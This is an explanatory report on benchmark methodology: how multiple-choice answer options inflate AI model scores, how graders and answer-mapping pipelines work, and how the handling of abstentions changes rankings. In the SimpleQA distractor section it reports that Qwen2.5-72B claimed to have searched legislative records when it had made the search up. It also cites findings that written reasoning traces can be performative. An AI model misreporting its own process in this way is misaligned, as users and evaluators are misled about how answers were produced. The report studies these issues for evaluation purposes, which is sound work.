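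Other researchers correct the multiple-choice score for chance, using the rescaling described earlier, (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), before comparing it with the free-form score. In the example, 0.90 becomes 0.867, and the gap is 0.267, whereas E is 0.20. The gap is always E multiplied by k/(k − 1), which is 4/3 for four options. E measures the extra correct answers on the multiple-choice test, while the chance-corrected gap estimates how much that test overstates the share of questions the system can answer unaided. Figures from studies that use different methods are comparable only after conversion.

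Neither method separates tricks from partial knowledge. A solver who couldn't answer without the list may still know enough to rule out two of four options. The solver will then guess right half the time, and E counts the improvement over one in four as a gain from the options.

E also has a maximum of (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which a model reaches when it scores perfectly with the options. A model that correctly answers 77% of four-option questions without the options can't have an E above about 17 points, however well it uses them.

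### How large the gap is

Raman and colleagues ran their 27 models on 15 benchmarks, in subjects ranging from school science to economics and programming. Most came with answer options. For some that did not, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, they used existing multiple-choice versions whose distractors came from other models' wrong answers. The models could reason before answering in both conditions.

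Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% without options and so could gain at most 23 points.

Guessing doesn't explain these gaps, because nearly every model still scored higher with the options after its free-form score was topped up to allow for guessing. Reasoning models picked the option nearest to a wrong result in only about 23% of the questions that they got right with the options and wrong without them.

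Ran and colleagues made a similar comparison with 670 calculation problems from an atmospheric-science benchmark. In one condition, the model received four options and replied with a letter. In the other, it received no options and had to write a program that computed the answer. They tested three of the six models in both conditions. For the other three, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, they took the multiple-choice scores from the benchmark's creators.

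| Model | With options | Chance-corrected | Code, within 5% | Code, within 20% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
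| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows the chance-corrected score minus the code score at the loosest tolerance. The gaps range from 20 to 39 points, which corresponds to an E of 15 to 29 points. The problems are less varied than one might expect from their number, because they come from 67 templates with ten sets of numbers each.

The gap was smaller for the six news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested. Their accuracy fell from 86.9% with five options to 70% or 71% without them. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the six. Guessing among five options would raise the accuracy without options to 76% or 77%, so E is 10 to 11 points.

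### Questions that depend on their options

Part of these gaps may come from the option-dependent questions mentioned earlier. Raman and colleagues removed stems containing phrases such as "Which of the following", and stems that did not end in a full stop or a question mark. This left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, or 59%. But a search for phrases can't find questions that are vague. "What does a plant need to grow?" would pass both filters, yet a model that answers "water" fails if the listed answer is "sunlight".

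*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter, in which a language model judged whether each question was specific enough to have a single correct answer without its options. Of 1,000 sampled MMLU-Pro questions, 48.9% passed, as did 44.1% of 900 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. At least a sixth of the MMLU-Pro questions that passed the phrase filters would therefore probably fail this one. Models still scored lower without the options on the questions that passed this stricter filter, so vague stems can't explain the whole gap.

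A question can also depend on its options in less obvious ways. One of Suzgun and colleagues' questions was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind it gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. A free-form answer of 10% has a respectable source but is marked wrong. A list of options that included 7% but not 10% would at least hint at which figure the question's author had in mind.

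In their medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from all 2,576 questions in three benchmarks and did not exclude questions that can't be answered without them. Mean accuracy across the 14 models fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and the two models specialised in medicine fell furthest. Because the unanswerable questions count as model failures, the 31-point drop is an upper limit on the inflation.

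Evaluators can avoid the problem by starting from questions that never had options. Liu and colleagues did this with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with free-form answers. They kept each correct answer and added five distractors, written with the help of GPT-4.1 and checked by people. They then compared each model's accuracy with the score it would get by keeping its correct free-form answers and guessing at random on the rest, which is the baseline in Raman and colleagues' formula with k = 6. Both open and commercial models beat this baseline by a wide margin, as they did on a version of the benchmark with images. Because the questions were written for free-form answers, missing context can't explain the result.

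The distractors may explain part of it, though. One question is when House Resolution 7004 was introduced against Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota. Without options, Qwen2.5-72B answered 18 February 2021. When given six options, it chose the correct date, 24 February 2022. The five distractors were 21, 25 and 28 February 2022, 24 February 2021, and 23 September 2022. Both responses described looking up the date in the legislature's records, but the model had made up the search.

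Someone could find the correct answer from the options alone by combining the most common day, month and year. Five dates are in February, five are in 2022, and the 24th is the only day that appears twice. Nothing in the model's working shows that it used this pattern, but other distractors might have given a smaller gain.

Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting unsuitable questions instead of dropping them. After the rewriting, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU, partly because the task changed. Almost a fifth of the rewritten questions ask the model to judge every former option true or false, so it still sees the options but can no longer just pick the best one.

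### Strict graders and wrong keys

A grader that rejects correct free-form answers also widens the gap. Raman and colleagues graded with a fixed rule rather than a judge. For numbers, the rule rounds the reference answer to the precision of the model's answer, so an answer of 153 should match a reference of 152.7. But the function printed in their appendix turns 153 into 153.0 and rounds the reference to one decimal place, so it rejects the answer because 152.7 and 153.0 differ.

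For other answers, the function treats both texts as algebraic expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. This works for formulas, but it doesn't match synonyms such as "car" and "automobile". The researchers dropped questions whose reference answers the function could not process, but some of their 30-to-40-point gap probably still comes from correct answers worded differently from the reference.

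Ran and colleagues graded the same program outputs three times, varying the error tolerance. Accepting errors of up to 20% instead of 5% raised the scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points, so few of the failures were near misses. The conditions also differed on problems that ask for several quantities, because a program had to get all of them right, while a single correct letter earned full credit in the multiple-choice version.

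Wrong keys affected the comparison more than the tolerance did. Suppose a miscalculation had made the key to the freezer question 175 instead of 153, with 51, 96 and 204 as distractors. A system that correctly computes 153 is then marked wrong in free form, because its answer is more than 12% off the key. With options, 153 is missing, so the system picks 175 as the closest number and gets credit. The wrong key makes the options appear to help, even though the system had solved the question without them.

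An audit rejected 19 of the 67 templates. Removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points in the code condition, but by only 2 to 6 points with options. The chance-corrected gap shrank for all three models that the researchers had run in both conditions, from 30.8 to 15.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 20.5 to 12.1 for GPT-5.5, and from 38.3 to 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash. The rejected templates had therefore accounted for 30% to 50% of the original gap.

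The audit may also have removed some sound but difficult problems. Two independent solver models both contradicted the key in only nine of the 19 templates. In the other ten, two other models had flagged the template as defective, but the solvers disagreed with each other, which can also happen on a hard problem with a correct key. If the audit did remove sound problems, the smaller figures slightly understate the gap.

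Judges are more flexible than fixed rules but can also be too strict. Suzgun and colleagues used three judges from different developers, and all three agreed on 805 of 850 answers. Replacing one judge with another changed no chatbot's gap by more than 4 points. The judges could still make the same mistakes, but E would be zero only if they wrongly rejected about 13 of every 100 answers.

A small check of the grader gives much less assurance. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about online tutoring videos, reports that two models lost 12.1 and 11.7 points without labelled options. A text-matching program graded the free-form answers and agreed with a human check on 48 of 50. With a sample that small, the program's true error rate could be as high as 13%, more than either drop.

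### The extra work of writing code

In Ran and colleagues' comparison, the model had to write a working program in one condition and choose a single letter in the other, so a model that understood the physics but programmed badly would appear to benefit from the options. To limit this effect, the researchers returned any program that failed to run, with its error message, and allowed up to five attempts. They did not return programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

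They also tested some models on 436 problems of their own, once with code and once with prose reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% with code and 88.1% in prose, and DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7% and 83.1%. Writing code therefore can't explain gaps of 12 and 27 points in these two models. They did not test the other four models in the table both ways. The researchers treat the gaps of the weakest models as upper limits, because two small climate-specialised models scored higher in prose than in code.

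### Which models gain the most

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures elimination without using free-form answers. It pools the options from several questions about the same text into one list. With five four-option questions, the model gets 20 options and has to assign one to each question. A model that recognises the correct answers can still find them, but one that had been choosing the least implausible of four options now also has to reject the answers to the other questions, many of which look plausible. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the *elimination credit*.

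This avoids the problems of vague question stems and strict graders, because the correct answer is always on the list. A longer list might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers ran a control with lists of the same length, replacing every distractor with the correct answer to a question about a different text. Every text model then did at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice test, so the length of the list had not lowered the scores.

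On QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, the elimination credit ranged from 3 points for the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 24 points for the two weakest. The weakest model among the news chatbots also lost the most, but Raman and colleagues found the largest raw gaps among large models and reasoning models. The difference may be due to how much the models could reason. Eltahir and colleagues had their models answer with little or no reasoning, which left less opportunity to work backwards or try again, so the models that gained most were those with the most questions they couldn't answer. A strong model with time to reason can get much more out of the options.

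Answer options can change which of two models ranks higher on a benchmark. If weaker models lose more without the options, the scores spread out and the ranking stays the same, as it did for the six news chatbots. But models with similar scores can gain different amounts from the options. On the atmospheric-science problems that passed the audit, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 90.0% to 85.8% with options. When the models had to compute the answers, GPT-5.5 won by 66.0% to 57.7%.

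Answer options don't always raise scores by more than guessing would. Song and colleagues gave five models 300 problems from GSM8K, first without options and then with four numbers and "Something else". When one of the numbers was always correct, GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% without options and 83.7% with them, a gain equal to what guessing would add. GPT-4o, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B also scored within 3 points of what guessing would predict. The fifth model, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 48% to 11%. Its reasoning was correct on 46% of the problems with options, but it often failed to choose the option that matched its result. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and "Something else" may have reduced the gain because a model whose result wasn't listed could choose it instead of trying again.

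Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on MMMU rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with the options and fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. A developer who tracked only the multiple-choice score would have missed the decline. On MMLU-Pro, neither score changed by more than a point.

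## Mapping a free-form answer to an option, step by step

An evaluator who withholds the options still has to grade what the system writes. If the benchmark's answer key is a list of letters, the evaluator can convert each free-form answer into a letter and compare it with the key. This allows the evaluator to reuse the benchmark and its scoring script, and the result looks comparable to an ordinary multiple-choice score. A typical pipeline isolates the final answer, tries exact rules, calls a model if the rules fail, and applies a fallback if the model fails too.

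### Extraction and mapping

An extractor finds the option that the system has already chosen, as in "I'd go with the third one", while a mapper chooses an option for the system. A person can usually check an extractor's result by reading the response. A mapper's result also depends on how close an answer must be to an option to count as a match.

Piercy and colleagues use separate prompts for extraction and matching. Their extractor receives the valid options and the response, but not the question, and returns the option most clearly marked as the final choice. Their matcher, which this report calls a mapper, also receives the question and returns the option closest in meaning to the free-form answer. Both can return "none".

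Other pipelines use one prompt for both. An early example is in *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 3,200 questions about images. The tested models saw the options, but many replied in prose, for instance with the content of option A instead of its letter. If a rule could not find a letter, GPT-4 received the question, the options and the response, and picked the option most similar to the response. It could return "Z" if every option differed significantly in meaning from the response. One example in the prompt matches "a cute teddy bear" to the option "teddy bear", and another assigns "Spider" to Z because the options are a teddy bear, a rabbit, a cat and a dog.

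That prompt doesn't require the system to have seen the options, so an evaluator could use it unchanged on free-form answers. Mapping those answers is harder than the task the prompt was designed for, because a system that has seen the options usually repeats or paraphrases one of them.

The two tasks also overlap in a more recent prompt, from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models through developer access and through their public chatbots. The extractor accepts an option's letter, its text or a paraphrase of its text, and deciding what counts as a paraphrase already involves some mapping.

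### Isolating the answer and trying exact rules

The final answer is easy to lose among intermediate results. Here is a correct response to the freezer item:

Staff discard 36 samples, which leaves 204, and then send away 51, which leaves 153.

The response contains three of the four options, because the distractors 204 and 51 are intermediate results in calculating the correct answer. A rule that searches the whole response for an option's text matches all three and doesn't identify which one is the final answer.

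The simplest remedy is to have the system put its final answer in a fixed place. For example, one of the video systems that Piercy and colleagues tested has to give its answer through a dedicated "finish" command. If the responses already exist, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing among candidate answers. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to extract answers and defined such a rule. When a response contains several candidates, the one that follows the reasoning counts, but if there is no reasoning, the response has no valid answer.

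Exact rules come next because they take almost no computation and always give the same result. They work well when the final answer is identical to an option, or differs only in punctuation or a thousands separator. Looser rules can produce serious errors. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source toolkit that runs models on more than 80 benchmarks. A publicly posted copy of its *cmmmu.py*, the script for a Chinese-language benchmark of questions about images, first counts letters in parentheses, such as "(A)". If it finds none, it counts the capital letters A to D anywhere in the response, and if there are none of those, it counts occurrences of each option's text. It then selects the option with the highest count.

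In the correct response above, this script would find no capital A, B, C or D. It would then find 51, 153 and 204 once each and return "ACD", since some of the benchmark's questions accept several answers, and the response would be marked wrong. The script would count the reply "After both steps, 144 samples remain" as a choice of A because "After" begins with a capital A. This kind of error is less likely on the Chinese benchmark the script was written for, because Chinese prose contains few Latin capitals.

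Even a rule that looks for an explicit phrase can extract the wrong letter. The first pattern that Wang and colleagues print matches the word "answer", then a colon or a space, then a single letter. In "The answer is C", it would pick up the "i" of "is". Their pipeline limits such errors by also sending every response to a model and using the model's result whenever there is one. Liu and colleagues' MMBench pipeline calls the model only after the rules have failed to find an answer. This takes fewer model calls, but it leaves any wrong letter found by a rule uncorrected.

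Yu and colleagues show that different rules can produce very different scores. Three evaluation frameworks, all relying on text patterns, scored the same model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on the GSM8K maths problems. The frameworks may also have prompted the model differently, but the 2.2% score reflects the scoring method more than the model's arithmetic.

Rules that look for option letters should not be used on free-form answers. A system that has not seen the options can't have chosen a letter, so any letter in its answer means something else, as in "vitamin C."

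### Calling a model

In MMBench, the rules extracted a letter from 91.8% of GPT-4V's responses but from only 64.8% of those by a weaker model, VisualGLM. Passing the rest to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 3.6 points for GPT-4V and 23.2 points for VisualGLM. The rules match fewer answers when the answers are free-form, particularly if the options are phrases or sentences, so more of the score depends on the mapper.

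The mapper has to see the options to choose among them, but it should not be told which one is correct. A mapper given the correct answer can favour it in doubtful cases, which would raise the score. If an evaluator is willing to reveal the correct answer, the distractors no longer serve a purpose, and answer matching is the simpler design.

Whether to show the stem is a harder decision. Piercy and colleagues do so because many distractors differ from the key only in the detail that the question asks about. Without the question, they explain, the matcher picks whichever option the answer most resembles overall. Consider this item about a video:

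What does the man do just before he opens the gate?

- A. He ties up the dog
- B. He leads the horse out
- C. He saddles the horse
- D. He feeds the dog

A system writes, "He ties up the dog, then opens the gate and leads the horse out." Options A and B each match part of this answer, and only the question shows that the first part is the relevant one. Short answers such as "the second" or "no" may also mean nothing without the question.

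But a mapper given the stem can also answer the question itself. Suppose a system leaves out the discards in the freezer item, takes a quarter off 240, and answers 180. The nearest option is D (204), which is 24 away, while the key, C (153), is 27 away. A mapper given only the answer and the options, and required to pick the closest, would choose D, so the answer would count as wrong. A mapper also given the stem can work out that the result should be 153 and assign the answer to C.

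This matters even if the mapper can't fully solve the problem. Stems and options alone were enough to beat chance in Piercy and colleagues' no-video test, and their matcher sees both. If the free-form answer is vague, the matcher could choose the option that looks most likely. Withholding the stem reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because one option can look more likely than the others even without the stem.

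To prevent this, MMBench's prompt instructs the model to match on literal meaning only and not to draw inferences from its own knowledge. The instruction is sensible and easy to add, but it can't guarantee that a capable model ignores an answer it has already worked out. An evaluator could also show the stem only for items that need it, such as the gate question, and withhold it when the options are numbers or names that an answer can match directly. Another precaution is to use a less capable mapper. When Liu and colleagues scored MMBench with four different extractors, including a 7-billion-parameter open model, no tested model's accuracy changed by more than about 1.4 points. That result covers only extraction, though, and a small model might struggle with the finer judgements that mapping requires.

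Showing the mapper the system's working creates a worse version of the same problem. The working can clarify an answer such as "the second group", but the mapper can also use it to reach a conclusion that the system did not reach. Weidener and colleagues withheld the working from their BixBench mapper.

### The closest option or an equivalent one

What counts as a match depends on the instruction given to the mapper. A mapper told to pick the closest option assigns 144 to C, while one told to accept only an equivalent option finds no match.

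The main advantage of the closest-option rule is that it tolerates differences in wording. The key may say "to keep the proteins intact" where the system wrote "so the enzymes don't degrade", and a strict mapper might reject the match because one mentions proteins and the other enzymes. The rule also resembles what a system does in an ordinary multiple-choice test when its own result is not listed, so it is defensible for predicting the score with options. It is a poor way to measure how often the system can produce the answer, because getting closer to the key than to three distractors is much easier than being right.

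An equivalence rule can be too strict, for example by rejecting "about 150" as a match for 153. For numbers, the evaluator can set a tolerance in advance and check the match without a model. A tolerance such as Ran and colleagues' 5% would accept 150. Prose has no such scale, so the model's prompt needs examples of acceptable and unacceptable matches, preferably including an answer that is close to an option but wrong.

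Several published prompts fall between the two. MMBench asks for the most similar option unless all of them are "significantly different" in meaning, and Piercy and colleagues ask for the closest unless none is "a reasonable match". Both leave the threshold to the model doing the mapping. Mappers may differ on whether 144 is reasonably close to 153, and the same mapper may apply a looser standard to sentences than to numbers.

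### Allowing the mapper to abstain

An equivalence rule makes sense only if the mapper is allowed to return "no match". A mapper that must return a letter will assign every answer to an option, including refusals and nonsense.

*MRAG-BENCH* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can use retrieved images, comes close to this. Its pipeline looks for an option letter, then for an option's text, and then calls GPT-3.5-turbo. According to the paper, the pipeline picks an option at random if GPT-3.5-turbo finds no match, but the printed prompt tells GPT-3.5-turbo to output only A, B, C or D, so it has no way to report that nothing matches. The effect on scores was probably small because the tested models had seen the options and rarely needed this step, but it would be much larger with free-form answers.

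The case against abstention is that a cautious mapper may reject correct answers that use unexpected words. An evaluator can guard against this by reading a sample of the abstentions. It helps to record the reason for each one, because they have different causes:

- The system refused, asked for clarification or ran out of space before answering.
- The system gave a clear answer, such as 144, that is not on the list.
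- The answer was ambiguous and fitted two options equally well.
- The mapper's own reply was malformed, or the call failed.

Only the last is clearly not the system's fault, and in that case the evaluator can run the mapper again. A clear answer that matches none of the options is normally wrong, since a correct answer should match the key.

The exception is a faulty item. Piercy and colleagues had annotators recheck LVBench, a benchmark of questions about long videos. For 219 of the 1,530 answerable items, the annotators had to rewrite the text of the correct answer. On some of these, a correct description of the video may have matched none of the original options. Correcting the items raised the mapped accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash from 67.7% to 70.2%. If several systems abstain on the same item, that is therefore a good reason to check its answer key.

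### What to do when nothing matches

The pipelines described so far handle failure in different ways:

| Pipeline | Had the system seen the options? | What the model receives | If nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (MMBench) | Yes | Question, options, response | "Z", which counts as wrong |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Question, options, response | Random option |
| VLMEvalKit (*cmmmu.py*) | Yes | No model involved | Random option |
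| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Question, options, response | "No valid answer" |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Question with options, response | Dropped from the accuracy |
| Piercy and colleagues, extractor | Yes | Options, response | Wrong |
| Piercy and colleagues, matcher | No | Question, options, free-form answer | Wrong |

Only the last row is a mapper in the strict sense. The fallback can also differ within one toolkit. Duan and colleagues describe a general procedure in which a language model picks the closest option if exact matching fails, but the CMMMU script picks at random without calling a model.

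Suppose that on 100 four-option items, a mapper assigns 60 answers to the key and 30 to distractors, and can't place the other 10. The score then depends on the fallback:

- If the 10 count as wrong, it is 60/100, or 60%.
- If the script picks a random option for each, it is (60 + 10 × 1/4)/100, or 62.5% in expectation.
- If the evaluator drops them, it is 60/90, or 66.7%.

In general, let c be the share of all items assigned to the key and u the share with no match. The three scores are

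c,  c + u/k  and  c/(1 − u).

The last can also be written as c + u · c/(1 − u), where c/(1 − u) is the system's accuracy on the items that the mapper could place. The three rules therefore give each unplaced item a credit of zero, 1/k, or that accuracy. Dropping the unplaced items amounts to assuming that the system would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if it tends to refuse or ramble when a question is hard.

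Counting the items as wrong is the safest choice for measuring what a system can produce, because a user who gets an unusable answer has not received a correct one. But this penalizes poor formatting as well as ignorance. Yu and colleagues argue that a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning should not treat an irrelevant response as an error. Their argument is partly convincing when a system has clearly misread the output instructions. However, excluding such responses from the score can reward a system for not answering. A system that answered only its 10 easiest questions, all correctly, and refused the other 90 would score 100%.

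A random pick mimics a test-taker who guesses when stuck, which makes the score more comparable with one from an ordinary multiple-choice run. But it also credits the system with answers it never gave, and it adds noise. In the example, the score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and rerunning the script on the same responses could change it. An evaluator who wants to include the guessing credit can instead add u/k, which gives the expected score without the noise.

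When few items are affected, the choice hardly matters. Wang and colleagues extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses, so dropping the rest could change their overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Mapping free-form answers to options leaves far more items unmatched. Piercy and colleagues' matcher left 3.2% to 20.6% of answers unmatched, depending on the system and the benchmark.

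On EgoSchema, whose questions have five options, the fallback would have changed how the systems rank. The table compares Gemini 3.6 Flash, which watched the video directly, with three agentic systems, which search a video in several steps. Piercy and colleagues report the first two columns of figures, and the other two are calculated with the formulas above.

| System | Abstentions | Counted as wrong | Guessed (expected) | Dropped |
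|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.5% | 73.9% | 75.0% | 78.2% |
| Gaia | 4.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Active Video Perception | 7.1% | 72.1% | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| Deep Video Discovery | 14.7% | 67.3% | 70.2% | 78.9% |

Deep Video Discovery ranks last if abstentions count as wrong and first if they are dropped. With 500 questions, the differences in the last column could be due to chance, and the researchers did not set out to rank these systems. But the last column alone doesn't show that one system failed to give a matchable answer to one question in seven. Publishing the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions would let readers calculate the score under either rule.

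## What changes when the mapper cannot see the working

Suppose a system gives this unfinished response to the freezer item:

Staff discard 36 samples, which leaves 204. They then send 25% of the remainder to another laboratory. Answer: 204.

The system described the second step but didn't carry it out. A mapper that receives only "204" picks option D, and the answer counts as wrong. But if it receives the whole response, it can subtract a quarter of the 204 samples itself and pick C, which gives the system credit for a step that the mapper performed.

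Withholding the working makes this kind of help much harder, but it also removes information the mapper may need to understand the answer.

### How the working can raise a score

In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) gave the mapper the system's full response, including the working, and the options, but usually not the stem. They told the mapper not to solve the question again, and to pick the closest option even if the match was poor.

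A mapper can follow such instructions. One school science item asks which of four things is not part of an atom, and the correct answer is "isotope". The open model Phi-4 answered correctly when it saw the options. Without them, it included the nucleus in a list of things that are not part of an atom. When Phi-4 then mapped its own response to the options, it still picked "nucleus".

On a quantum physics question, the same mapper did part of the calculation. Qwen2.5-7B had stopped at a general formula and a list of the terms to insert into it. Phi-4 inserted the terms, simplified the result and compared it with the options. Withholding the working would not have prevented this, because the formula and the terms were also in the final answer. Similarly, if a system answers the freezer item with "240 × 0.85 × 0.75", the mapper can finish the calculation. Withholding the working therefore gives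 weaker protection when the final answer is incomplete.

Yan and colleagues also changed the mapper while keeping the responses fixed. On ARC, the school science benchmark, the three smallest models gained 5.5 to 7.3 points when Phi-4 mapped their responses instead of the models doing it themselves. Llama 3.1-8B rose from 80.4% to 87.7%, above the 82.5% it scored when shown the options.

Phi-4 may be better at reading untidy working. It may also have supplied knowledge that the smaller models lacked, since it scores 95.7% on ARC when given the options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which Phi-4 scores only 58.1%, the same swap added 0.5 to 4.5 points. That fits the second explanation, though there may also have been fewer correct answers to recover on such hard questions.

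The researchers tested their mappers by replacing the system's working with explanations by the human experts who wrote the GPQA questions. Six mappers picked the right option for 95.5% to 99.3% of these explanations. This is good evidence that they can follow sound working. But every explanation was correct, so the test couldn't show whether the mappers would correct faulty working.

Working can also contain a better answer than the system's final one. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) split models' working on competition mathematics into parts, derived an answer from each part and took the most frequent one. This raised accuracy by up to 13% on one year's problems and up to 10% on the next year's. A mapper that reads the working could similarly choose a correct value that the system reached and then abandoned, giving the system credit even though a user would have received the wrong answer.

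### What the mapper loses without it

Some answers are ambiguous without their working. Suppose a question asks what percentage of 25 samples failed a test. The system counts 16 failures, divides by 25 and writes "0.64". The options include 0.64% and 64%. The working shows that the system meant 64%, but a mapper given only "0.64" may pick 0.64% because it looks more similar.

If an answer doesn't clearly resemble one option more than the others, the mapper may choose based on its priors about the options. For example, if a system answers the enzyme question with "it has to do with the cold", a mapper with some knowledge of biochemistry will probably pick the correct option, and the system gets credit for the mapper's knowledge.

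The order of the options can also affect which one the mapper chooses. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four small models answer MMLU questions without options, and then had each model map its own saved answers to the options. They repeated the mapping on the same text with the options rotated. The chosen option changed at least once on 12.6% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and on 49.4% for Llama 3.1-8B, with the other two models in between. Some changes may come from randomness in the hosted models, but rates this high suggest that many of the answers did not determine an option by themselves.

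A mapper that can't see the working also can't tell whether a correct answer came from correct reasoning. Suppose a system misreads the freezer item and sends away a quarter of the samples before discarding 15%. It goes from 240 to 180 and then to 153, which matches the answer key, so it gets full credit. A system that remembers "153" from its training data also gets full credit, as does one that guesses it.

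Mapped accuracy from bare answers therefore shows whether the final answers agree with the key, as far as the mapper can match them, but not whether the method was sound. Agreement is still some evidence of a sound method when the answer is hard to guess, and few systems would produce exactly 153 by chance. But if the mapper picks the closest option, it will mark any whole number from 125 to 178 as correct, which makes agreement much weaker evidence.

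Showing the mapper the working doesn't turn the score into a measure of method either, because the mapper still returns only a letter. An evaluator who wants to know about the method has to grade the working separately, and even then the written steps are imperfect evidence:

- *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic maths problems whose working a program can check. Models trained on working that belonged to unrelated problems never wrote a valid derivation, yet still answered 82% of problems correctly when these resembled their training problems.
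- *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined 784 medical questions that two versions of a model had both answered correctly. Among the steps that received a definite verdict, 22.1% were wrong for one version and 37.5% for the other.
- *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it. Some of the later steps may therefore have played no part in producing the answer.

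### Choosing with the record, or mapping the bare answer

Piercy and colleagues ran the closest available experiment on how much access to the working changes scores. Each search by their three agentic video systems leaves a record of the system's messages and everything its tools returned. The systems first searched and answered without seeing any options. The researchers then used the same searches to produce two kinds of multiple-choice score.

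For one score, they restored the saved record, revealed the options and had the agent choose one in a single final call. They call this last-step replay, which is one form of their method, *Option-Delayed Replay*. For the other score, their mapper matched the agent's free-form answer to an option without access to the video or the record.

Three systems and six benchmarks give 18 pairs. Each cell below shows the mapped accuracy, then the accuracy when the agent chose while able to see its record, then the ordinary multiple-choice accuracy, all in per cent.

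| Benchmark | Gaia | Deep Video Discovery | Active Video Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 78.4 / 85.5 / 85.5 | 72.9 / 81.3 / 81.2 | 72.1 / 82.3 / 83.1 |
| EgoSchema | 72.8 / 80.8 / 81.0 | 67.3 / 75.0 / 73.8 | 72.1 / 69.6 / 71.8 |
| LVBench | 67.8 / 79.2 / 82.3 | 58.3 / 70.3 / 73.7 | 56.5 / 77.6 / 76.3 |
| QBench-Video | 60.8 / 65.6 / 68.3 | 52.1 / 57.9 / 60.9 | 62.6 / 76.4 / 77.7 |
| Perception Test | 73.6 / 78.9 / 80.6 | 56.4 / 68.9 / 69.8 | 67.7 / 77.1 / 78.2 |
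| Video-MME v2 | 47.2 / 66.6 / 67.8 | 34.1 / 44.7 / 45.0 | 42.1 / 58.1 / 59.4 |

Choosing with the record scored higher than mapping in 17 of the 18 pairs, all except Active Video Perception on EgoSchema. The average difference across all 18 pairs was 10 points. Scores with the record were within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice in every pair, and sometimes above it.

Two controls tested whether the replay procedure itself had raised the scores. In one, the researchers resumed the saved searches without revealing the options and then mapped the resulting answers. Accuracy did not shift systematically, so resuming a search made little difference. In the other, they ran new searches, with no saved record, and revealed the options only at the final call. These runs scored slightly higher than replay.

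The researchers also revealed the options halfway through the search. The agents didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video, but their choice of tools changed somewhat. Searches for clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions, while inspections of frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. Deep Video Discovery's accuracy was higher than with ordinary multiple choice on some benchmarks and lower on others. Piercy and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage of multiple choice arises when the agent answers, and little comes from using the options to guide the search.

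### What the 10-point difference can mean

Hiding the record from the mapper may not explain the whole difference, because the two procedures also differ in other ways. For example, the mapper's abstentions counted as wrong, while the agent had to choose.

On LVBench, the mapper abstained on 10.0% of Gaia's answers. Crediting each abstention with the one-in-four chance of a random guess raises the mapped accuracy from 67.8% to 70.3%, still far below the 79.2% that Gaia scored with its record. Counting every abstention as correct would raise it only to 77.8%, so at least part of the difference must come from questions on which the mapper picked a wrong option.

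Applying the same correction to all 18 pairs, using each benchmark's chance level, shrinks the average difference from 10 points to about 7.5. Choosing with the record still scores higher in 17 pairs. If the abstentions are dropped instead, it scores higher in only 13, so the size of the advantage depends noticeably on how abstentions are treated.

The mapping also used a different model from the replay. During replay, Deep Video Discovery used OpenAI's o3 to make its final choice, and Active Video Perception used Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the mapping model is worse at comparing descriptions of a video, part of the difference in scores comes from its weaker ability and would remain even if it could read the record.

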